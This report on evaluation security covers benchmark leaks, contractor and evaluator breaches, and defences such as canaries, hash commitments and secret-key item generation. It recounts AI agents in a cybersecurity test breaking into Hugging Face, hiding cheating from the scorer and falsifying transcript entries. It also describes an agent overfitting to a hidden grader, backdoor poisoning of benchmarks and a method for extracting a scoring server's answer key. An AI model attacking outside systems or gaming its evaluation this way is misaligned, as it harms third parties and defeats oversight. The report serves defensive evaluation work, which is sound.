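| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised one of its internal services, rebuilds it and resumes the tests. |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's production systems. |
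| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym run, and it begins stopping the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

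Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know which model the system used. It had shut the agents out about two days after they got in. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own, even though its staff had seen agents misbehave in the same test in June. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

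ExploitGym's maintainers did not help run OpenAI's test. The owner of a private benchmark can therefore lose its data through someone else's evaluation, without being able to supervise the agents or read their transcripts.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any model. The agents had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from this group. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

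Some of these tasks may just be hard, but others have no legitimate solution. The agent that started the main message board had concluded, after hours of work, that the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. In its first message, it asked for ideas. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in when they had harder tasks and larger reasoning budgets.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. If that share is the same across the benchmark, it amounts to roughly 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had passed some impossible tasks in an unintended way.

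AISI had a smaller incident with the same cause. It had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and no information leaked. Evaluators usually look for faulty tasks because they make scores unfair, but in both cases the faulty tasks also led agents to attack systems outside the test.

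### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded that the agents meant to steal the test solutions to avoid solving the challenges. OpenAI's report likewise says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. This is plausible, since the agents took benchmark files, but it doesn't account for something they already had.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents could compute the correct flag for any of their tasks.

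ExploitGym calculates each flag from details of the task and a secret value, much as the payroll test could generate its payslips from a script and a secret starting number. The test was running with the default secret value, as one agent suggested within an hour. Another agent later obtained a real flag from its target and confirmed that the calculated flag matched it. Greenblatt (2026) says in a separate summary that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

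The agents didn't use it, because they thought doing so would get them disqualified. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that each transcript would get a second check to see whether the agent had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents went to Hugging Face mainly hoping to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

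OpenAI said that its scorer differed from the published one and did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. The agents could have scored perfectly on the first evening by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Wijk and colleagues' account fits the evidence better, at least for the agents that led the effort. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. OpenAI's own finding that 93% of the discussed tasks were unsolved also supports their account. The company's report describes agents trying to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, which would make little sense if they had lacked only the answers.

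Hundreds of agents were involved, so some may well have been looking for solutions. The CyberGym files they took don't show whether any were, because a benchmark archive can contain the scorer and other test material as well as the answers.

Hugging Face has also become less definite about what the agents found. Its 27 July timeline originally said that they had accessed "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets", as quoted by skybrian-links, and the security company Elastic repeated this in its summary. On 30 July Hugging Face changed the wording to describe an apparent connection, as quoted by Schneier on Security. It is therefore not established that the five datasets contained working answer keys, and accounts that say they did may be relying on the earlier version.

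The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues had serious limits, most of which they acknowledge. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the main model, and their remit excluded events after 13 July. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

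These weaknesses make the counts less certain than the account of motive. The investigators found that their AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make an agent's conduct look better than it was. It is harder to see why this would make the readers mistake a search for answers for a search for the scorer. The calculated flags don't depend on how anyone interprets motive either, since an agent had checked one against the real flag.

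### Why the scorer can be worth more than the answers

An answer key normally contains the answers a test taker should submit. The ExploitGym agents could already work those out for every task, but they treated them as useless until they could find out what else the scorer would examine. Information that the scorer did not check how they had obtained the flag would have been more useful to them than any file of solutions, because it would have let them pass every task they had been given, including the impossible ones.

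An agent in the payroll test could likewise have found the expected payslips but suspect that the scorer also inspects the repaired program. If the agent reads the scorer's code and sees that it compares only payslips, it can write a program that prints the right figures without repairing anything. If the code does include an inspection, the agent learns what a fake repair has to look like to pass.

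Keeping the scorer secret had mixed results at OpenAI. Without information about which checks were running, the agents held back flags that would have given them false scores. But this also gave them a reason to spend days attacking other systems to find out. Running the check that deterred the agents and changing the default secret would have been better protection, because knowing how the scorer worked would have been less useful.

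Transcripts of other runs can reveal how the scorer behaves even if its code is inaccessible. With enough of them, a reader can compare passing and failing attempts and work out what the scorer accepts. One of the first things the ExploitGym agents sought from Hugging Face was a set of transcripts of another model, GLM-5, taking CyberGym.

NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts, and suggests that developers might release solution write-ups only on request so that models don't come across them. But transcripts of successful runs can contain solutions too, and releasing material only on request may not keep it from models. The GLM-5 transcripts were already available only on request. Agents applied for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face wherever they could, and a few of their requests succeeded.

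## Who holds evaluation data, how it has leaked, and how access is restricted

Most of the people who could leak a private test have permission to read at least part of it. If the university group hires outside help to expand its payroll test to 500 tasks, several organisations will end up with copies of the files that the group can't easily track or delete.

### The copies of one private test

| Holder | What it can normally read | What a lapse exposes |
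|---|---|---|
| Authors | Everything, including the list of tasks that count | The whole test |
| Paid expert | The tasks that person writes or checks | A small share of the tasks, with solutions |
| Data contractor | The work of all its experts | Possibly several customers' tests at once |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, unless the owner encrypted them | Restricted files from many owners |
| Outside evaluator | Tasks, answer key, scorer and transcripts | The whole test, and sometimes access to unreleased models |
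| Model developer | Every prompt and its model's replies | The tasks and some working solutions |

A single expert can do only limited damage. Someone who wrote 20 of the 500 tasks could leak 4% of the test. If a model that can already solve 40% of the tasks memorised 90% of the leaked solutions, its score would rise by only about two points.

A data contractor recruits such experts and collects their work, so a thief who breaks into its systems could get all of it at once. The contractor may also have copies that nobody thinks of as test material, such as screenshots taken while an expert is writing a task. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that a breach at one contractor exposed screenshots of workers' computers.

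A hosting platform lets the owner of a file decide who may download it. To download Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* benchmark from Hugging Face, users have to log in, accept conditions and share their contact details. The owner knows who asked for a copy but has little control over what they do with it. A break-in at the platform can bypass these requirements, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

An outside evaluator needs the tasks and the means of scoring them. If it tests models from several developers, its transcripts may together contain solutions to nearly every solvable task.

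The developer can log both the tasks and the model's replies, and some of those replies are working solutions. It won't know which ones work unless the evaluator gives it the result for each task or it pays programmers to check.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a data contractor whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that connects software to AI services. The malware collected login credentials from companies that installed the infected tool. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirmed that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information.

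Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor gave each customer the findings that concerned that customer and did not publish them. It did not mention test items, answer keys or scoring rubrics in either of its public statements.

Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and support tickets. Unconfirmed reports cited by Nolan suggest that customers' datasets were also compromised.

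The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the breached data, based on court filings and the hackers' claims, as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It adds that the breach may have exposed customers' labelling protocols and training strategies.

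Whether the thieves took any evaluation material has therefore not been publicly established. The claimed sizes don't help settle this. The three listed categories account for the full four terabytes, but several hundred written tasks and their answers might take up only a few megabytes and could be in the database or source code.

Customers know more than the public, but their reactions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects, according to The Next Web. Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision unless Mercor doesn't consider Meta a frontier lab. A customer whose test was stolen could replace it without telling anyone,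 so the lack of public complaints is weak evidence that nothing was taken.

Some of Mercor's evaluation material was already public by March. In January, Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues (2026) had published all 480 tasks of a Mercor benchmark of office work in *APEX-Agents*, with the rubrics and reference outputs, so a thief gained nothing by stealing them. Mercor now offers an open subset on its page for *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* and says it keeps the full task set private so that developers can't train on it.

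On the same page, Mercor offers to license more than 50,000 other tasks built by the same network of experts. Selling to the developers it ranks is close to the conflict of interest that Truong and colleagues worry about. It could affect scores even without a leak, because experts who wrote test tasks may write similar ones for sale, and training on similar tasks can raise a score, as the MuSR experiment showed.

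### The stolen key and the open viewer at METR

METR, the evaluator whose staff helped investigate the OpenAI agents, had two security incidents of its own in 2026. It published a detailed account of both and believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which the researcher had made reachable from the internet behind a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the software and had done little to check it. A bug in the software switched off the login without warning, so anyone could use the server for several days.

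An intruder got an agent on the server to reveal METR's access key for publicly available models. The intruder also set up a way to get back in and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR's staff were used to seeing heavy usage and meaningless error messages during large evaluations, so neither seemed alarming. Some users of its dashboard could not see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a limit. METR was not paying for the usage, so it had no budget to run out, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on the key.

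When staff realised that no evaluation explained the increase, they traced it to the server. They revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key.

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money, and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen passwords, and sent phishing messages to staff.

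Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have given visitors access to unpublished records. The viewer let visitors query a database and by default returned only published records. METR meant the database to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive models by mistake.

The attackers had probed the vulnerable part of the viewer in passing before METR knew about the campaign. After the tip, METR switched off nearly all its public services, including the viewer. It restored the viewer a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR took the viewer down again and paid the researcher a reward.

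METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug. It considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the right files and download them without triggering any error messages. The attackers did not return to the viewer after METR restored it.

### How METR divides its data

METR sorts the data it works with into four classes:

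| Class, from least to most sensitive | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and output from private models, or output that includes reasoning the developer normally hides | Keys to private models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards |
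| Highly sensitive information | Details such as a model's architecture, training process or release date, or a developer's internal incidents | None |

The key stolen in March belonged to the second class. The researcher had no access to the third or fourth, so the intruder could not have got a key to an unreleased model from that server. In May, data from the third class was in a database meant for the second. METR had protected the database according to what it was supposed to contain, so the misfiled transcripts had weaker protection than METR's rules required.

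METR (2026) had described its information barriers in February, a month before the theft. It divides information into six confidentiality levels and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating that model can prompt it or read its replies. They work in a separate copy of METR's evaluation software that other staff can't open.

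METR's staff log in with physical security keys or similar devices, and most services accept only approved computers. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because they could reveal a secret just by confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

These barriers mainly protect developers' secrets. More of METR's staff can access its own tasks, and it eventually publishes much of this work. That is reasonable for METR, but a group that relies on a secret answer key, like the university group, has to classify transcripts by the test as well as by the model. Under METR's classes, a transcript of a public model taking the payroll test would belong to the second-lowest class, even if it contained solutions to the held-out tasks.

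### Which control addresses which failure

METR's rule that researchers see only the models they work on is an example of least privilege, giving each person or program no more access than its job requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends least privilege for outside evaluators, along with separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job among several people. In the payroll test, the person who runs the models doesn't need the expected payslips, because a colleague can score the saved repairs later on another computer. A thief who breaks into the first computer then gets the tasks without the answer key, and an agent that searches that computer for answers won't find them.

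Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that disable themselves, and METR has shortened the life of its credentials. If the March intruder used the credits at a steady rate, a key that expired after a week would have reduced the loss from $600,000 to about $200,000. But the intruder still had access to the server and could have taken the replacement key if the researcher had put it there.

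Logs show who opened what, but they do little to stop a theft if staff have learned to ignore the alerts. Since the incidents, METR has started recording more database queries and model usage, removed meaningless alerts, and added spending alerts to API keys where it can. Logs also help after an incident, because an evaluator that can't tell whether an intruder opened the answer key may have to write a new test even if nobody took the old one.

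Separating public systems from internal ones keeps a mistake in a public service from exposing private files. METR's transcript viewer was public, but its queries reached a database that also held unpublished data. METR now runs public applications in a separate environment. It also requires a security review before researchers put an application online, and has clarified its rules on keeping METR credentials or data on other people's equipment. These last two changes address the March failure, which happened on a server outside METR's infrastructure.

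Attackers can also use a publicly accessible service against other companies. OpenAI's agents launched the July attack on Hugging Face from a testing environment hosted by Modal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal as saying that its customer had left the environment open for anyone on the internet to run code.

None of these controls stops an authorised holder from misusing data it needs for its work. Contracts are meant to prevent such misuse. Charnock and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for each evaluation. A contract can forbid a developer from keeping the test prompts or training on them, and can give the evaluator a legal claim if it does. However, the evaluator must first discover the breach, and may have only a suspicious score as evidence.

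### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-known case of a developer having authorised access to a test of its own models. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could read the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

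Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these arrangements. The contract prevented Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI until OpenAI gave permission, which it did shortly before announcing its o3 model. Epoch AI could still have told contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and it accepted that it should have been more open with them.

A "verbal agreement" barred OpenAI from training on the FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI said in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That is weak protection for an answer key, because outsiders had no written terms to examine. OpenAI may well have kept to the agreement, and nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests otherwise.

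In the same reply, Epoch AI mentioned a held-out set "unseen" by OpenAI that made independent checks possible. Epoch AI was more cautious in its formal clarification, saying that it was still finalising the 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions.

Having the questions is a considerable advantage. Epoch AI estimates on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. A large company could afford to pay specialists to solve 50 of them. The set therefore protects much less well against a developer willing to pay for more solutions than against one that trains on the solutions it was given.

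The set is also small. If a model's true ability were 40% on both the 250 problems with shared solutions and the 50 without, the standard error of the difference between its two scores would be about 7.6 points. A tester could take a gap seriously only if it reached roughly 15 points. Comparing the two scores could reveal wholesale memorisation, but a developer that used the solutions sparingly would probably escape notice.

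In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the benchmark. It has published 12 of the 338 remaining problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. The corrections might help detect misuse, because a model trained on the old answer key might still give the wrong answers that Epoch AI has since changed. If OpenAI's models repeated these errors much more often than equally capable models from other companies, that would be suspicious but not proof of misuse, because a model can independently make the same mistake as a problem's author.

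Epoch AI has adopted a different rule for its newer collection of unsolved problems. Nobody knows the solutions, so there is no answer key to steal, but there are verifiers, programs that check a proposed solution. On the collection's page, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI offers access to the verifiers for a fee and promises to grant it uniformly, with no exclusive rights. This removes the advantage of a single sponsor, although a developer that doesn't pay is still worse off than one that does.

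### Published rules for outside evaluators

Published rules cover what evaluators should receive in more detail than how they should protect it. Charnock and colleagues describe two frameworks and note that neither explains in concrete terms which kind of access is necessary when. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions that include enough technical access to assess the system.

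*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It describes the standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent". Developers can also strongly influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

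An evaluator can volunteer for a general security audit. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an independent auditor's opinion on the security of METR's production evaluation platform. A Type 1 report assesses whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a single date, here 1 August 2025, but doesn't test whether they work over the following months. The researcher's personal server in the March incident was not part of METR's infrastructure, so the platform's controls would not have protected it, however well designed they were.

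Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards mostly to protect the developer from the evaluator. They worry, for example, that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, or that leaked details of a model's safeguards could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

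This works for documents that people read in a room. A test is harder to protect from the developer in the same way, because the model has to process every task on a computer somebody controls. Some researchers therefore want to use secure enclaves, hardware-protected areas of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.

More thorough audits could also create more copies to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and the higher levels require auditors to rely less on the company's word and see more of its confidential information. That access makes auditors more attractive targets, so they need stronger security at those levels.

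### Benchmarks altered by their distributors

Anyone who can replace a benchmark's files can tamper with them. In the simplest case, a distributor changes the answer key so that good models fail or bad ones pass. The owner can undo this change, or an edit to the scorer, by restoring a clean copy.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) show that tampering can also damage models. An attacker plants altered examples in a benchmark, or in separate training data advertised as a way to improve the score. Training on these examples raises the model's score, which gives the developer a reason to keep using the data. It also gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input has a certain feature.

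The researchers tried this on three kinds of task with two small models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. They used five scenarios, which differed in whether the attacker controlled the training data, the test data or both, and in how the developer used them. In all 30 combinations, the attack raised the benchmark score and planted the backdoor. The hidden behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of cases on inputs the models had not trained on, even though the attacker had altered only 2% to 10% of the examples.

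In one scenario, the developer used an AI model to write new training examples based on the test items, then removed any that closely resembled the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. A filter based on similarity to the test can miss what the model will learn from the examples, as with the paraphrased items that Spiesberger and colleagues studied.

If a developer uses a benchmark only to measure its model, altered test items can't give the model a backdoor, because it never trains on them. The model can still acquire one from official practice data or a separate training set, both of which are normal to train on. The attack also works on developers that cheat by training on the test itself. A developer that buys a stolen test set to raise its score has little way of knowing what the seller has added.

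Comparing the files with a trusted copy would expose changes made by a hosting platform or a thief, but not those the benchmark's creator put in from the beginning. Restoring a clean copy doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the altered data. The developer would have to find and remove the backdoor or go back to an earlier version.

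## Technical means of keeping a test secret

### Encryption and restricted downloads

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. If the university group encrypts its 500 payroll tasks before uploading them to a hosting platform, a thief who breaks into the platform can't read them, provided the group keeps the key somewhere else. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* reports that BrowseComp's key was the benchmark's canary string, a marker that benchmark authors make public on purpose.

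Encryption stops protecting the tasks once the test begins, because the model has to read them, but the answers can stay out of its reach. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) recommends keeping the answers in a separate privilege domain, a part of the system that the agent's account has no permission to open. It also warns that the test environment has to be more secure than the target. For an agent on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out of its container may be easier than finding a subtle flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library.

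Another suggested test is to tell agents to cheat and give them a budget, such as $10,000. If the agents can't break the environment within that budget, the evaluator treats it as effectively secure. This test is useful, but it provides little evidence that the environment would withstand next year's models or a thief with more money.

Gated downloads, like the one for Mercor's benchmark, keep out automated web crawlers but rely on recipients to follow the conditions they accept. An owner can put a different canary in each copy so that a leaked file can be traced to its recipient, but two recipients could compare their copies to find and remove the differences.

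### Canaries

Benchmark creators put canary strings in their files to ask developers not to train on them, and to find out afterwards whether developers complied. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The BIG-bench tasks included one long random string so that developers could discard any document containing it. Many later benchmarks included the same string, so a developer who already filtered for it would exclude the new tests as well.

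It is unclear how well canary strings have worked. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced one, so their training data must have included text containing it. That text did not necessarily include any answers, because people also put canary strings in blog posts about evaluation.

Google filters out text that contains benchmark questions rather than text that contains a canary string. The post's author considers this weaker, while a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger and would prefer to use both methods. Using both makes sense. Matching the questions catches a copy from which somebody has deleted the canary. But Google can't search for the questions of a private test it has never seen, so if one leaks with its canary intact, only the canary filter would catch it.

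A developer can also be wrong about what it trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic then corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test set, and replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set it had not trained on.

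Someone who deliberately trains on a stolen test can delete a visible canary string. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden canaries that change how a model responds to certain prompts if it has trained on the document. For completely paraphrased documents, it reports an AUC above 0.86, meaning the method would rank a model trained on the document above an untrained one more than 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good evidence for an investigator but too weak to prove an accusation by itself. The paper's estimates of how detectable each canary is are based on earlier research, so the figure may not hold for a large commercial model.

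Canaries can also show that a model has opened a forbidden file during a test. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend hiding random values where an honest test taker has no reason to look. The university group could put a fake file of expected payslips containing an invented employee number on the agent's computer. If the number appears in the agent's answer, the agent has read the file and the group should discard the score. To catch an agent that reads the file without repeating the number, the group must also monitor file access from outside the agent's environment.

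Whoever runs an agent could try to filter out such markers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested this while studying how to trace AI agents to their owners. Visible canary codes on web pages usually reached the agent, more than 60% of the time even when another language model extracted the text first. A filter that removed anything resembling an identifier stopped more of them, but it also cut the agents' success rate on hacking puzzles from 46% to 27%. A filter aimed specifically at the canaries cut the success rate to 9%. The drop may be smaller on tasks that contain fewer random-looking strings.

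### Hash commitments

The owner of a secret test could change it after seeing the results, but a hash commitment lets others detect the change. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a modern function such as SHA-256. The owner publishes the fingerprint before the test and the file afterwards, so anyone can check that they match.

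Suppose the group wants to commit to the answer to one yes-or-no question, and writes 1 for yes and 0 for no. It publishes the answer's SHA-256 fingerprint, 64 characters beginning with 6b86b273. A test taker can find the answer by computing the fingerprints of both 0 and 1. The one for 0 begins with 5feceb66 and the one for 1 begins with 6b86b273, so the answer is yes. A payslip total would be hardly any safer, because there are only a million amounts from 0.00 to 9,999.99, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second.

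The group can prevent this guessing by adding 32 random bytes to the answer before hashing it, and keeping the bytes and the answer secret until the test is over. A guesser would then have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possible values of those bytes for each answer, which is not feasible. If the group wants to reveal its answers one at a time, each needs its own random bytes, since revealing the first answer would otherwise reveal the bytes that protect the rest.

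Cruz and Aji suggest publishing the fingerprint of an encrypted archive. The random encryption key then makes guessing the contents impractical. The organisers should also commit to that key, because some encryption methods let a dishonest owner prepare one archive that opens as two different files under two keys.

A commitment shows only that the file has not changed. The answers in it may be wrong, and the owner may have shared it with someone. An owner could also commit to several versions and later reveal the one with the most convenient results, so observers need to know that the owner made only one commitment.

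### Items generated from a secret key

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) describes a test that its owner can easily replace after a leak. The test covers calculations that hospital physicists make, such as the machine setting for a prescribed radiation dose. Ten programs generate the questions. Each program uses a number called a seed to choose the clinical details, then computes the correct answer from them.

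The seeds for the practice questions are public, but Nusrat derives the seeds for the real test from a 32-byte secret key using HMAC-SHA256, whose output nobody can predict without the key. The same key always produces the same 1,200 items, 600 of them calculations and 600 checks of a colleague's work. If the items leak, a new key can produce another 1,200. Nusrat also published a hash commitment to the items' parameters, put a canary in every item, and scores other people's models on request.

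The key can't stop a company from recording the prompts when its model takes the test, and Nusrat can't respond to a leak without knowing about it. The programs are public, so a developer can generate unlimited practice questions of exactly the kind on the test. The programs also compute the answers, so an agent that could download the programs during the test might be able to use them to solve an item from the numbers in its prompt.

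Changing the key also doesn't correct mistakes in the programs. After testing 12 models, Nusrat found that some questions about radiation shielding misstated points in the report they were based on or left them unspecified. The grader had marked nine calculations by the four best models wrong, but four of those calculations had followed the report. An earlier check had missed the problem because the two separate versions of the solution code, which agreed on all 60,000 items in a trial, came from the same specification.

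This method suits questions whose answers a program can compute. The university group could easily generate new employees and pay rates, but a programmer would still have to invent any new kind of payroll fault.

### Rotating and retiring items

An owner who can't generate a whole new test can replace part of it regularly. Suppose all 500 payroll tasks leak and the group replaces the oldest 100 every three months. A model with a true ability of 40% that recalls 90% of the leaked answers would score 94% at first. Its score would fall by about 11 points after each replacement, to 83%, 72%, 62%, 51% and finally 40%. The leak would therefore inflate the model's score for more than a year, and the group would have written 500 new tasks by the time the effect ended.

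That assumes the new tasks stay secret, although the group has to send them to developers each time it tests a model. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that testing one model can expose the items to the developer's next model. Test writers who add items after a model comes out can also choose ones that favour or handicap it. The fairest arrangement would be to write the test before the models' release, give it to all of them at once and never use it again. Wohnig and colleagues admit that this would be a lot of work for test writers and make it harder to compare models that took different tests.

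Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks for comparison over time and adding new ones. This is a sensible compromise, but the permanent tasks would be the most valuable to steal.

### How a scoring server leaks its answers

A scoring server keeps the answer key on a computer that the test's owner controls. Test takers send in their answers and receive only a score. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that CodaLab, Codabench and EvalAI provide software for this. They add that the scores can gradually reveal the test's contents, even if the server never releases them.

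Suppose a server holds the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no items. A test taker who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet gets about 500 items right, and its score differs from 500 by an average of 12.6 in either direction. The test taker then inverts every sheet that scored below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes, so a score of 490 becomes 510. The 200 sheets now average 512.6 correct answers, or 51.3%.

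A single sheet like this is almost worthless, but the test taker can combine all 200 by taking the majority answer to each item. For any one item, an average of about 102.5 sheets have the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The right answer is therefore about 0.36 standard deviations above the 100 votes it needs, which gives it a 64% chance of winning. For k sheets and n items:

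expected accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 0.8 is roughly such a variable's average distance from zero. With 1,000 items, the formula gives:

| Random sheets submitted | Expected accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 96% |

If the scores are exact, the test taker could instead change one answer at a time and learn the whole key in about 1,000 submissions. But the majority vote still works if the scores are slightly inexact.

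Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a version of this attack that keeps the sheets scoring at least half and discards the rest. They proved that, with probability two-thirds, it beats guessing by at least some constant times √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles this guaranteed gain. In a simulation with 12,000 items, the server computed its public scores from 4,000 of them. The attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000, but its score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

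Something similar can happen without random answer sheets if a developer tries many settings and keeps whichever scores best. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that had built legitimate programs for detecting network attacks. The agent then called the grader 128 times to choose the cut-off values that scored best on the hidden test, and the judge accepted the result as valid.

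Cioppa and colleagues report that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. That is 100 scores per task, compared with 0.2 per item in the example. The formula doesn't apply directly, because the submissions came from many teams and weren't random, but the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

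The simplest defence is to limit submissions. Someone who can submit only five random answer sheets can expect to score 52%. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, because one person can open several accounts. For a leaderboard that already restricts its feedback, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a bound in which the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The organisers of ToothFairy2, a dental imaging challenge that Cioppa and colleagues discuss, counted only each team's latest submission. They later found accounts with suspiciously identical scores and removed the duplicates.

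The owner can also report scores less precisely. Blum and Hardt show that their attack still works even if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, that is about 3.2 percentage points. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which gave practically no protection.

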